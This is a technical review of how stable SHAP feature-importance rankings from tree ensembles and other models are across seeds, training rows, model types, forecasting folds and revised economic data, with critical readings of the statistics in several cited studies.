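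### The breast cancer data

Stability improved most on a classification dataset of 569 breast tumour samples, with 30 features describing cell nuclei. Radius, perimeter and area carry much the same information, and 21 pairs of features have a correlation above 0.9. On this dataset, Caraker and colleagues kept the data split fixed and retrained with new seeds. Stability was 0.376 for the single best model, 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH. A random forest reached 0.922 without averaging across models.

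The 0.376 score probably overstates the effect of a seed, because each repetition also reselected the best of 30 settings. Choosing among 200 settings gave an even lower score, 0.339. When many settings predict almost equally well, a small disturbance can change which one is selected. The published comparison doesn't include a single boosted model with fixed settings, so it can't separate the improvement due to averaging from the improvement due to keeping the settings fixed.

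*The Attribution Impossibility* looks at individual pairs in the same dataset, using 50 XGBoost models with fixed settings. In the feature names below, "mean" refers to the average nucleus in a sample and "worst" to the largest ones:

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
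| mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

The most strongly correlated pairs were not the ones that changed order most often. The pair in the last row rarely changed order because one of its features was clearly more important.

Changing the boosting library made little difference. Of 435 pairs, 162 had a flip rate above 10% with XGBoost, 183 with LightGBM and 160 with CatBoost. In a separate comparison, switching from TreeSHAP to permutation importance raised the number of unstable pairs from 180 to 396. Of the 180 pairs unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, which suggests that the models and data are a common cause.

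### Seeds, rows and settings

The count of 162 came from models that each had a new train-test split as well as a new seed, and it fell to 102 when all the models shared the same rows. Another experiment in the paper directly compares the effect of the seed with that of the choice of training rows. When 50 models shared the same training data and the seed determined which 80% of rows XGBoost used for each tree, 67 pairs were unstable. When the seed was fixed and each model was trained on its own 80% of the rows, with no further sampling, 45 pairs were unstable.

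The paper describes the instability from changing rows as "comparable or greater". The highest flip rate was slightly greater, at 0.51 against 0.47, but the number of unstable pairs was a third lower. The result also depends on how much the data changes. Two random 80% samples of the same dataset share most of their rows and come from the same period, while a new month of demand data may differ more. The two counts for seed variation, 102 and 67, come from separate runs that may have had different settings, so each is best compared only with the other count from its run.

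With row and column sampling turned off, the seed had no effect on XGBoost, and all 50 models produced identical rankings. The paper's short code example changes random_state but sets neither sampling option, so if the installed version leaves sampling off by default, anyone who copies the example will train the same model 25 times.

Tuning did little to stabilize rankings in the paper's simulations. Across 27 combinations of learning rate, tree depth and number of boosting rounds, the lowest flip rate was 38.7% at a correlation of 0.5 and 47.2% at a correlation of 0.9. The number of rounds had the largest effect, about two percentage points.

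Data quality mattered more. In a simulation with 20 correlated pairs and 30 models, 12 pairs were unstable when the data were complete, and all 20 were unstable after 10% of the values were removed at random. The paper's explanation is that missing values reduce the effective sample size, which lets more models fit the data about equally well. This could matter for forecasts based on sensor or weather records with gaps. Class imbalance had a similar effect in a classification simulation, where 7 of 20 pairs were unstable with balanced classes and all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as common as the other.

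### How many models to average

In its summary, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging at least 25 models and gives the resulting flip rate as below 1%. But in the paper's simulations at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. The text on another simulation reports a rate below 1% at 25 models, but the caption of the accompanying graph describes a different quantity, the coefficient of variation of the averaged scores.

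Resampling the cases used for SHAP left the flip rate between 16% and 19%, because the SHAP values came from the same model each time. Ranking two features only when their confidence intervals did not overlap gave flip rates of 0.2% to 3.1%, but left nearly half of the pairs unranked.

The number of models that a pair needs depends on its Δ/σ ratio, the average gap relative to its noise. Averaging M independent models divides σ by √M, so the averaged scores reverse their order with probability Φ(−√M Δ/σ). Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires

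M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

This gives 3 models for a ratio of 1, 11 for a ratio of 0.5 and 121 for a ratio of 0.15. Averaging 25 models is enough only if the ratio is at least 0.33.

The hardest pair in the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area, has a ratio of about 0.15. Its observed flip rates can be compared with the formula:

| Models averaged | Observed flip rate | Φ(−0.15√M) |
|---|---|---|
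| 1 | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 31.8% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 22.7% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14.4% |

Averaging ten models made no visible difference, and at 25 the order still reversed 30% of the time. There were no reversals at 50, probably because all the averages came from the same pool of 50 models. If each model can appear only once in an average, there is only one possible average of 50, so the order cannot vary. The paper instead treats the lack of reversals as evidence that the average gives the true order. Sampling with replacement would have allowed the averages to differ, and the formula suggests that about one in seven would then have reversed the order.

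The same problem probably makes the result at 25 look better than it should, since two sets of 25 models from a pool of 50 share half their members on average. A proper test would train several separate groups of 50. In the existing models, the two features have average scores of 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of about 4%, and few practical decisions would depend on which came first.

### Noise from the explainer

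Explainers that rely on sampling add their own noise, and Man and Chan's early work on seeds measured this noise instead of the effect of retraining.

A control experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* separates the effect of background sampling from that of retraining, using neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. Across 20 runs of Kernel SHAP on one fixed network, each with a new background sample of 50 cases, 11% of feature pairs were unstable. With 200 background cases, 4% were unstable. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% were unstable. The order of worst perimeter and worst area never changed in the fixed network, but its flip rate across the trained networks was 40%. Retraining caused much more instability than background sampling in this experiment, though the proportions may differ for tree ensembles.

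Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that either training or the explainer can cause most of the disagreement, depending on the dataset. They gave each a separate seed so they could change one and keep the other fixed. They tested six types of model, including random forests and XGBoost, on three classification datasets. Retraining caused most of the disagreement on German Credit, which has 988 rows, and on Diabetes, which has 392. The explainer caused most of it on ACS Income, a US census dataset with 45,960 rows.

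A plausible reason is that more training rows made the models more alike, while the explainer still used only 100 background cases. The high dimensionality of the income data, which the paper also mentions, is unlikely to be the cause because the dataset has eight features, the same number as Diabetes and half as many as German Credit.

These results concern explanations of single predictions, and Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP even for the tree models, so the results do not directly measure the stability of a global TreeSHAP ranking. However, most of the explainer noise came from redrawing the background sample, and TreeSHAP results also depend on the background data. An analyst who draws 100 new background cases for every run may therefore see rankings change even though the SHAP calculation is exact.

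The choice of stability measure also affected the results. The Euclidean distance between two sets of SHAP values was often small even when their top three features differed. In German Credit, one feature was clearly ahead and the next few were nearly tied, so tiny changes in their values were enough to reorder them. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement in top-3 lists with a baseline of randomly disturbed copies of one ranking, and often found similar levels of disagreement. But they set the disturbance to match the variability they observed, so the similarity is weak evidence that the disagreement is large.

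### Trees in a forest

The easiest way to reduce seed noise in a random forest is to add trees. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange, 2026) recommends first tuning the forest for accuracy, then keeping the other settings fixed and adding trees until the importance scores stop changing. The paper cites earlier research in which stable importance scores needed substantially more trees than stable accuracy did. It also quotes Breiman and Cutler, whose early documentation of random forests mentions using up to 5,000 trees to stabilise importance scores when there were many variables.

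When two features are nearly identical, a tree predicts almost the same values whichever one it splits on, so accuracy stabilizes long before each feature's share of the SHAP importance does.

Porvatov and colleagues' experiments cover only the first stage. Their method searches for the smallest forest whose out-of-bag score has almost stopped improving. This score measures how well the forest predicts each training row using only the trees that did not train on it. The method chose fewer trees than the usual rule of thumb for most of the standard benchmark datasets, but more for some datasets with very many features.

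A forest chosen this way may have too few trees for a stable SHAP ranking, so the second stage adds more. Neither Porvatov and colleagues nor Caraker and colleagues track how a regression forest's SHAP ranking changes as the number of trees grows, so the support for this step comes from the mathematics of averaging and from studies of other importance measures.

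## Repeated training on real datasets

Several studies retrain the same kind of model many times on a real dataset and compare the resulting SHAP rankings. This is similar to an analyst rerunning a pipeline, so it gives a realistic idea of how much a published ranking could change. Changes in the ranking can be attributed to the seed only if nothing else varies, and many of these studies also changed the training rows.

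### The top of the list and the tail

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Ali Alawi Balfaqih and Mansur Arief predicted whether shipments of medicines and test kits travelled by air or by truck and ship. Their dataset has 5,964 shipments and 47 features. Four are numerical (quantity, value, unit price and weight), and the other 43 are yes-or-no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups. They trained six models, including a random forest of 300 trees and a boosted model, 100 times each. They computed SHAP values for the first 20 replications, which gives 190 pairs of rankings per model.

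The tree ensembles had a lower Spearman correlation than the linear model (0.76 to 0.79 against 0.917) but the most stable top-five feature lists. The average overlap between lists was 0.80 for boosting, 0.76 for the forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. If no two lists from the same tree ensemble differed by more than one feature, 40% of the boosting pairs and 28% of the forest pairs were identical.

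Noise among the low-ranked features is enough to produce this pattern. Randomly shuffling m neighbouring places in a list of p features lowers the expected Spearman correlation by m(m² − 1) / (p(p² − 1)). With 47 features, two simple cases show the effect:

| What changes between models | Expected Spearman | Expected top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom 29 features, in random order | 0.77 | 1.00 |
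| The top 10 features, in random order | 0.99 | 0.35 |

The tree ensembles resemble the first case. The four numerical features get most of the credit, and the low-ranked features have scores close to zero. Fourteen of the 38 countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, so any one of them is usually missing from a sample of 100 test shipments. A single sampled shipment can move its country past many others in the ranking. The linear model is probably less sensitive to which shipments are sampled, because the SHAP value of a linear term is roughly its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Every country indicator therefore gets some credit for every shipment, including those that went elsewhere.

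These figures do not isolate the effect of the seed. Each replication used a new 80/20 split, so two models shared only about 80% of their training rows, and the 100 explained shipments also changed. Balfaqih and Arief used Kernel SHAP for every model, with 400 sampled feature subsets per case and a background of 25 points derived from the training data. Kernel SHAP can add considerable noise. When Hwang and colleagues reran it for a neural network on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the feature that usually ranked first for a prediction did so only 70% of the time. Averaging over 100 shipments cancels some of this noise, but not the part that comes from their shared background. TreeSHAP would have avoided sampling feature subsets for the tree ensembles and could have covered all 1,193 test shipments. Changing only the seed would probably have given more stable rankings, since using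 the same rows for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs by more than a third in the breast cancer data.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with different seeds to predict credit card default among 30,000 customers in Taiwan. They had 79 features after turning categories into indicators. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models give the same ranking and 0 when there is no overall agreement. The result was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.977. The features with the five best average ranks finished in these places:

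| Feature | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-month payment delay, September | 4 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September bill | 0 | 0 | 56 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| September payment | 0 | 0 | 29 | 49 | 17 | 5 |
| August payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 46 | 49 |

The credit limit and the payment delay swapped places in 4% of models, but third place varied much more. The counts imply that the September bill completed the top three in 56 models, the September payment in 29, and a feature outside the table in 15. Two models picked at random would therefore have the same top three only about 40% of the time, despite the near-perfect Kendall's W.

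Ranks varied most in the middle of the list, where one repayment indicator, which recorded whether a customer used revolving credit in August, took 25 different places between 15th and 61st. Many customers probably use revolving credit for several months in a row, so the indicators for neighbouring months would carry similar information.

Lin and Wang do not say whether all 100 models used the same training rows. They describe the settings as defaults, which in XGBoost normally leave row and column sampling off. With sampling off and the rows fixed, the seed would have had no effect, so a new data split for each seed may explain much of the variation.

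### Random forests

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the seed in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*. They used 5,396 matches from five European leagues and trained a forest to estimate each match's goal difference from 17 event counts, such as shots and tackles. The forest predicts a number, as a forecasting model does, but this is not a forecast because the events come from the match whose result it estimates.

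One study trained each model with five seeds and used TreeSHAP for the forest. The mean Spearman correlation between seeds was 0.990 for the forest and 0.909 for a neural network. The test errors of XGBoost and support vector regression did not vary across seeds, so the data split was probably fixed.

With 17 features, swapping two neighbouring features lowers Spearman by about 0.0025, so the average of 0.990 corresponds to about four such swaps. The average does not show whether any of them affected the top of the list, and five seeds give only ten pairs to compare. Still, the forest was much more stable here than in the freight study. Possible reasons include the fixed split, the exact SHAP calculation and the absence of dozens of rare indicators.

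Tsai and colleagues then applied the same trained models to 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The forest's Spearman correlation between seeds was 0.988, while the neural network's fell to 0.231. They did not retrain on the university matches, so the 0.988 only measures agreement on these 17 matches between forests trained on professional ones. The forests also ranked features substantially differently for the university matches than for the professional ones. A forest's ranking can therefore be almost unaffected by the seed and still depend heavily on which cases the analyst averages over.

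Random forest feature rankings also depend on the training rows, especially in small datasets. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports random forest importance scores, which are not SHAP values, for 100 random 80/20 splits of three education datasets. On the large OULAD dataset, the top feature scored 0.512 and the second 0.137, with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.004, so the two are extremely unlikely to swap places.

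On the smaller Higher Ed dataset, the top three features scored 0.131, 0.073 and 0.064, with standard deviations of 0.028, 0.030 and 0.016. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the formula Φ(−Δ/σ) gives a flip rate of 8% for the top two features and 40% for the second and third. These rates may understate the effect of new data, because any two of the random training sets share most of their rows.

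*Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results* (Vos, van Eijk and colleagues, 2024) compared two seeds for random forests on several public datasets. One was a breast cancer dataset with 683 samples and 10 features, different from the 30-feature dataset in the earlier experiments. With an 80/20 split, cell size ranked first under both seeds, but the next four places changed considerably. With 10-fold cross-validation or leave-one-subject-out validation, bare nuclei ranked first instead. In this example the top feature changed with the validation method but not with the seed, though two seeds are too few to estimate a flip rate.

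### Different kinds of model

Rankings can also change when an analyst switches to another model with similar accuracy. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importance scores over the 20 replications before comparing models, which removes much of the noise from retraining. The top-five overlap between models still averaged only 0.44, or about three shared features, and ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00 (all five). Correlations over all 47 features were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features had little importance in any of the models.

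The linear model and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on destination countries. The tree ensembles and the largest neural network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. Mean test accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%, and the forest was significantly more accurate than the linear and neural models. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how well the models learned the task, not only from the Rashomon effect.

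Tree ensembles may agree more with each other than with other kinds of model. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) used data on 615 patients and 12 features. The SHAP rankings from a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM had Spearman correlations of 0.923 to 0.958 with each other, but only 0.517 to 0.643 with those from a linear model and a support vector machine. The explainer may account for part of this gap, since Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and Kernel SHAP for the other two models. All five models ranked the liver enzyme AST first.

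Agreement between tree ensembles was weaker on the 30-feature breast cancer dataset. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, Bamodu, Nezam and Chung (2026) trained one model of each type on a single data split. Worst perimeter, worst concave points and worst area were the top three features in all three models, but a different one came first in each. Across 15 features, the correlations between models ranged from 0.67 to 0.86.

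Bamodu and colleagues attribute some of this variation to the difference between boosting and random forests. But in the earlier experiments, where the data splits also changed, retraining XGBoost alone reversed the order of worst perimeter and worst area in 48% of models. Comparing one model of each type therefore cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the model type.

### How common unstable pairs are

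*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public datasets, most of them from OpenML CC-18, a suite of classification benchmarks. For each dataset, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and computed mean absolute SHAP on a fixed set of up to 500 cases. Each model had 50 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the features.

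They examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and classed a dataset as unstable if at least one of these pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 20 models, this means that at least three put the pair in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable:

| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 | 35% |
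| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 | 93% |

The survey does not include random forests, and its classification benchmarks are quite different from most forecasting problems. According to the survey, the benchmark suite also may not represent production datasets from which analysts have removed correlated features.

They repeated the analysis on eight datasets with three groups of settings. Five datasets were unstable with the original settings, four with deeper trees, and six with shallow trees and a higher learning rate. The settings therefore affect which datasets count as unstable, but instability was common with all three.

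Datasets with more features are more likely to contain an unstable pair partly because they contain more pairs. Ten features form 45 pairs and thirty form 435. If each pair independently had a 1% chance of being unstable, 36% of ten-feature datasets and 99% of thirty-feature datasets would contain at least one unstable pair. The survey considers only correlated pairs, which are fewer, but their number still grows with the number of features. The jump from 35% to 93% therefore does not show that individual pairs are less stable in datasets with more features.

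The paper gives two figures for the survey's statistical power at the 10% threshold, 32% and about 60%. According to its appendix, a pair with a true flip rate of 10% has a 32% chance of appearing in the less common order in at least three of the 20 models, and a pair with a true flip rate of 15% has about a 60% chance.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound and suggests a true figure of 75% to 85%, because the survey often misses pairs near the threshold. But power for a single pair differs from power for a dataset with many pairs, and stable pairs can also cross the threshold by chance, so the 68% could be too high as well as too low. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, at least one would cross about 90% of the time if the pairs varied independently, though real pairs do not.

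One unstable pair of features is enough to class a whole dataset as unstable, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking. So even if the 68% figure is accurate, it does not mean that 68% of SHAP rankings are useless. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature, but the survey did not measure how often that happened.

Another set of results in the paper counts unstable pairs in individual datasets, using boosted models and the same 10% threshold. These counts include uncorrelated pairs, and changing data splits probably contributed to some of them:

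| Dataset | Features | Unstable pairs | All pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 168 | 435 | 39% |
| Communities and Crime | 126 | 2,975 | 7,875 | 38% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 27 | 78 | 35% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 15 | 45 | 33% |
| Wine | 13 | 24 | 78 | 31% |
| Digits (0 or 1) | 64 | 572 | 2,016 | 28% |
| German Credit | 20 | 47 | 190 | 25% |
| Ames Housing | 76 | 643 | 2,850 | 23% |
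| Adult Income | 14 | 10 | 91 | 11% |
| California Housing | 8 | 1 | 28 | 4% |
| Iris | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

Ten of the eleven datasets have at least one unstable pair of features, but in every dataset most pairs keep the same order in at least 90% of models. The share of unstable pairs is more than ten times as high for breast cancer as for California Housing, a difference that is lost if both datasets are just labelled unstable.

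Which features flip also matters. In a closer look at German Credit, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports a flip rate of 40% across five models for job type and telephone ownership. Neither feature is among the top four in a ranking averaged over 25 models, so their instability gives little reason to doubt that checking account status comes first. Checking account status scores 0.87 in that ranking, about twice as much as loan duration, which is second at 0.44. Credit amount scores 0.43, so close to loan duration that the order of those two needs a separate check.

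In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, every pair of correlated features examined kept a stable order in the SHAP ranking. For example, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age has about three times the mean absolute SHAP value.

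## Rankings in forecasting models across folds, lags and data revisions

The rows of a forecasting dataset follow one another in time, whereas most of the datasets in the retraining studies treat each row as a separate case, such as a loan or a shipment. Analysts build many forecasting features from the past values of one series, which creates groups of correlated features. The relationship between the features and the target can also change over time, and each refit on new data changes the training rows. A ranking can therefore differ from last month's for reasons unrelated to the seed.

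### Lags and rolling means

Suppose an hourly series follows a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. The model receives the latest value, the value one hour earlier (a lag) and the mean of the last five values. Values k hours apart have a correlation of 0.9^k, which determines the correlations between the three features. If the noise is normally distributed, it also determines how often two features fall on the same side of their medians:

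| Pair | Correlation | Same side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value, lag | 0.90 | 86% |
| Latest value, five-step mean | 0.89 | 85% |
| Lag, five-step mean | 0.94 | 89% |

A split on any of the three features sorts most hours into the same two groups. In an AR(1) process, the latest value contains all the information in the series about the next one, so with unlimited data it should receive all the credit. In a finite sample, the other two features receive some of that credit because they are close substitutes for the latest value.

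Suppose that recent load contributes 60 megawatts to a forecast and temperature contributes 25. SHAP might assign 30 megawatts to the latest load value, 20 to the mean and 10 to the lag in one forest, but 22, 26 and 12 in a forest trained with another seed. The total for recent load is the same, but the top feature has changed from the latest value to the mean. The ranking also depends on how many versions of a series the analyst includes. If the analyst adds three more lags and all six load features share the 60 megawatts equally, each gets 10 and temperature moves to the top.

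In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) found that the SHAP ranking in day-ahead forecasts for a solar plant in Porto stayed stable when they retrained the model on different periods, but shifted when they removed correlated inputs. They conclude that SHAP values describe a model and not the plant.

*The Attribution Impossibility* tests this kind of feature engineering on simulated data, using rolling windows to turn five AR(1) series into 30 features. It reports training 50 XGBoost models on them. Of 30 pairs of features from the same series, eight (27%) had a flip rate above 10%. Six features from each of five series would form 75 such pairs, so the count apparently covers only some of them.

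| Source of the two features | Mean flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same series | 0.092 | 0.508 |
| Different series, same correlated group | 0.132 | 0.515 |
| Different series, different groups | 0.139 | 0.517 |

The least stable pair of features from the same series was a raw series and its five-step mean, with a correlation of 0.996. In a long AR(1) series, that correlation requires each value to be about 0.997 times the previous one, so this series hardly moved from one step to the next. Hourly readings of a slow-moving quantity might behave this way, but the series in the first example would not.

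The flip rates above 0.5 are again shares of model pairs that disagree, and they fit 30 models better than 50. With 30 models, a 13–17 split gives 0.508 and an even split gives 0.517, while 50 models cannot exceed 0.510. If the 10% threshold uses the same measure, a feature pair counts as unstable once two of 30 models reverse the usual order, so the 27% would include pairs that nearly all models ranked the same way.

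Pairs from different series flipped more often on average than pairs from the same series. This fits the earlier point that correlation alone does not make an order unstable.

### Drifting relationships and moving windows

Forecasters usually refit a model on either an expanding window, which keeps all past data, or a rolling window, which drops the oldest rows as it adds new ones. Consecutive expanding windows are nearly identical. A month added to 60 months of data makes up 1.6% of the rows, and one added to 200 months makes up 0.5%. Rankings from such windows can look stable even when the latest relationships have changed, because old data outweigh the new.

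Changes in the inputs can also change a ranking. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) reports that large reversals in the SHAP rankings of its tree ensembles often coincided with shifts in feature distributions. Weather features varied most over time, and their importance changed from month to month. This pattern does not show whether the weather took more extreme values or its effect on delays changed.

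A simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility* followed a ranking through 50 successive rounds of retraining. The features had a correlation of 0.9, and the authors added 5% noise to the data in each round:

| Round | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.342 |
| 31 | 0.181 |
| 50 | 0.420 |

By round 31, the ranking had little in common with the original. The paper attributes the later recovery to the noise reaching saturation, but independent noise keeps accumulating. If each round added noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the feature's own, the total would reach about 35% by round 50. Chance is a simpler explanation. With ten features, as in several of the paper's other simulations, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.33, so 0.18 and 0.42 are hardly distinguishable.

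The experiment also simulates worsening measurements, not a changing relationship between features and target. It is unclear from the description whether the seed changed between rounds, and the experiment has no control series of 50 models retrained without added noise. Some of the fall in Spearman correlation could therefore come from seed variation rather than the added noise.

### Agreement across time-ordered folds

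Xie and Tummala (2025), in *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics*, measured stability in three real forecasting tasks. They predicted blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for six patients, fine particulate pollution (PM2.5) 24 hours ahead at 12 stations in Beijing, and the electricity use of ten buildings one hour ahead. They divided each series into five time-ordered folds, so that models trained only on data from before the test period. They then ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP in each fold, using TreeSHAP, and averaged the Spearman correlation over all pairs of folds:

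| Model | Glucose | PM2.5 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.645 | 0.779 | 0.822 |
| CatBoost | 0.679 | 0.746 | 0.812 |
| LightGBM | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | 0.488 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| Classical gradient boosting | 0.533 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| AdaBoost | 0.501 | 0.775 | 0.650 |

The random forest had the most stable ranking for pollution and energy and the second most stable for glucose. Even so, correlations of 0.78 and 0.82 typically mean that about one in five pairs of features appears in opposite orders. The glucose and pollution models each had more than 100 features, so many of these reversals could involve features that hardly matter.

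The folds were not independent samples. If the five training windows contained one to five equal blocks of time, the shorter window in each pair lay entirely inside the longer one and was on average half as long. This overlap raises the agreement between folds, while seed noise in the forests, which had at most 200 trees each, would lower it. Xie and Tummala describe no repeated training with different seeds, so the correlations combine both effects with any real change over time.

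Rankings are probably less stable for glucose partly because lags swap places. The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, and Xie and Tummala note that the two most recent glucose lags can switch order between folds without affecting the predictions. They therefore advise clinicians to rely on groups of leading features, such as recent glucose trends, rather than the exact order. The top five features were mostly recent glucose readings, active insulin, time of day and recent carbohydrates.

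The pollution models had stable rankings but forecast very poorly. The forest explained 4.8% of the variance in the test period (R² = 0.048), and no model reached 10%. In the time-ordered folds, every model had a negative R², between −0.09 and −0.35, which is worse than always predicting the test-period average. Xie and Tummala explain that the models kept using the same weak but persistent predictors, including recent pollution, temperature, wind speed and hour of the day.

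Mean absolute SHAP doesn't measure forecast error, so a forest that learns the same misleading winter pattern in every fold will produce a stable ranking and poor forecasts. R² was negative in the folds where Xie and Tummala measured stability. Their rankings show which inputs the models consistently use, but the models don't predict pollution well enough to explain it. The results therefore don't support their suggestion that air-quality agencies could still use the rankings to attribute pollution to known drivers.

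The paper also describes an inverse relationship between accuracy and stability across the three tasks. The energy results contradict this, because the forest had its highest stability on that task with a test R² of 0.591. Three tasks with different features and forecast horizons are too few to establish such a pattern, but the pollution results alone show that a stable ranking does not guarantee a useful forecast.

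### Real-time and revised inflation data

Statistical agencies revise economic data after publication, so a model trained on today's version of an old series uses figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested whether using revised data changes the SHAP ranking of a random forest that forecasts US consumer price (CPI) inflation three months ahead. They used nine features, including current CPI inflation, payroll growth and inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. One forest used the figures available at each date and the other used the final revised figures, but both predicted the same revised outcome.

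Their SHAP calculation follows the forecasting process:

1. Train a forest on the data available up to month t.
2. Forecast inflation for month t + 3.
3. Compute the SHAP values for that one forecast.
4. Add a month to the training data and repeat.

The score for feature j is the average over all N forecasts:

I_j = (1/N) Σ_t |φ_j(f_t, x_t)|

Here f_t is the forest trained by month t, and x_t contains that month's features. No forest is used to explain a row it was trained on. With 208 forecasts, the score is an average over 208 forests. *Maximally Machine-Learnable Portfolios* (2023) used a similar method earlier, refitting every quarter and collecting SHAP values for the following three months.

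The ranking changed substantially:

| Feature | Real-time score | Rank | Revised-data score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.834 | 1 | 0.223 | 2 |
| Payroll growth | 0.332 | 2 | 0.214 | 3 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.107 | 3 | 0.072 | 5 |
| Treasury yield spread | 0.075 | 4 | 0.062 | 6 |
| GDP growth | 0.059 | 5 | 0.117 | 4 |
| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 6 | 0.778 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation between the full rankings on real-time and revised data is 0.65. PCE inflation accounts for most of the change, with a score 20 times as high on revised data. Forecast accuracy alone would not have revealed the change, because the root mean squared error was similar, at 0.917 percentage points on real-time data and 0.896 on revised data.

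CPI and PCE inflation are closely related, so this is partly another case of correlated features splitting importance between them. Their scores add up to 0.87 on real-time data and 1.00 on revised data. Treated as one "current inflation" feature, they would rank first in both cases. The evidence that revisions changed the importance of inflation as a whole is much weaker than the evidence that they changed which inflation measure the forest used.

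Agyekum and Obese argue that the forest learns not to rely on the first PCE figures because they are unreliable. In their data, PCE revisions have a standard deviation of 3.18 percentage points, compared with 0.095 for CPI. The largest PCE revision, 11.1 points, exceeds the highest CPI inflation rate in the evaluation period, 8.98%. Revisions this large are hard to believe. One possible cause is a change in the price index's base year, which would distort a growth rate calculated from values published before and after the change. If the same distortion entered the real-time features, the forest may have learned not to rely on them because of a data error rather than ordinary revisions.

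The ranking also depended on which forests and rows were used to calculate SHAP values. When Agyekum and Obese trained one forest on all the revised data and calculated SHAP values on the same rows, payroll growth ranked first with a score of 0.600 and PCE inflation second with 0.546. Overfitting may explain part of the difference from the walk-forward results, since SHAP values on training rows can overstate features that the forest used to fit noise. But the walk-forward scores also come from forests trained on shorter histories and exclude the earliest months.

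At this horizon, the forest's forecasts were less accurate than assuming that inflation would stay the same, which gave errors of about 0.81 points. Even the real-time ranking therefore comes from a model that a forecaster would have little reason to use. The SHAP comparison covers only this horizon, and rankings can change with the horizon, as *TempShap* (2026) found for some forecasting models.

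Agyekum and Obese report no repeats with different seeds. Seed noise is very unlikely to explain a change from 0.039 to 0.778 in an average over 208 forests, but it could affect the order of features with similar scores, such as PCE inflation (0.039) and the first inflation lag (0.031) in the real-time ranking.

### Testing contributions against outcomes

A stable SHAP ranking from a poor model raises the question of whether a feature's contributions have anything to do with the actual outcome. Joseph (2019), in *From interpretability to inference*, proposed a statistical test called Shapley regression. It regresses the observed outcome on the SHAP values:

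y_i = β_0 + Σ_j β_j φ_ij + ε_i

Because SHAP values satisfy local accuracy, the regression reproduces the model's prediction if every β_j is 1 and β_0 is the baseline. A coefficient near 1 means the outcome moves with the feature's contribution as the model predicts, while a coefficient near 0 means the contribution is of little use. Applying the test to held-out forecasts could show whether the stable contributions in the pollution models had any predictive value.

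Shapley regression can account for errors that are correlated over time, which matters for forecasts several months ahead because the forecast periods overlap. When applied to a linear model, it returns the original model. But Joseph warns that the regression coefficients do not show the size or direction of a feature's contributions. A feature with tiny SHAP values can have a highly significant coefficient, so significance cannot replace the SHAP ranking. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which uses Shapley regression to study inflation, therefore also describes a Shapley share for each feature.

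The test is still subject to the seed problem because its usual standard errors treat the SHAP values as fixed, although another seed would produce different values and possibly different coefficients. The regression also cannot precisely separate the effects of two correlated lags if their SHAP values rise and fall together, so both may be insignificant even when recent values of the series clearly matter.

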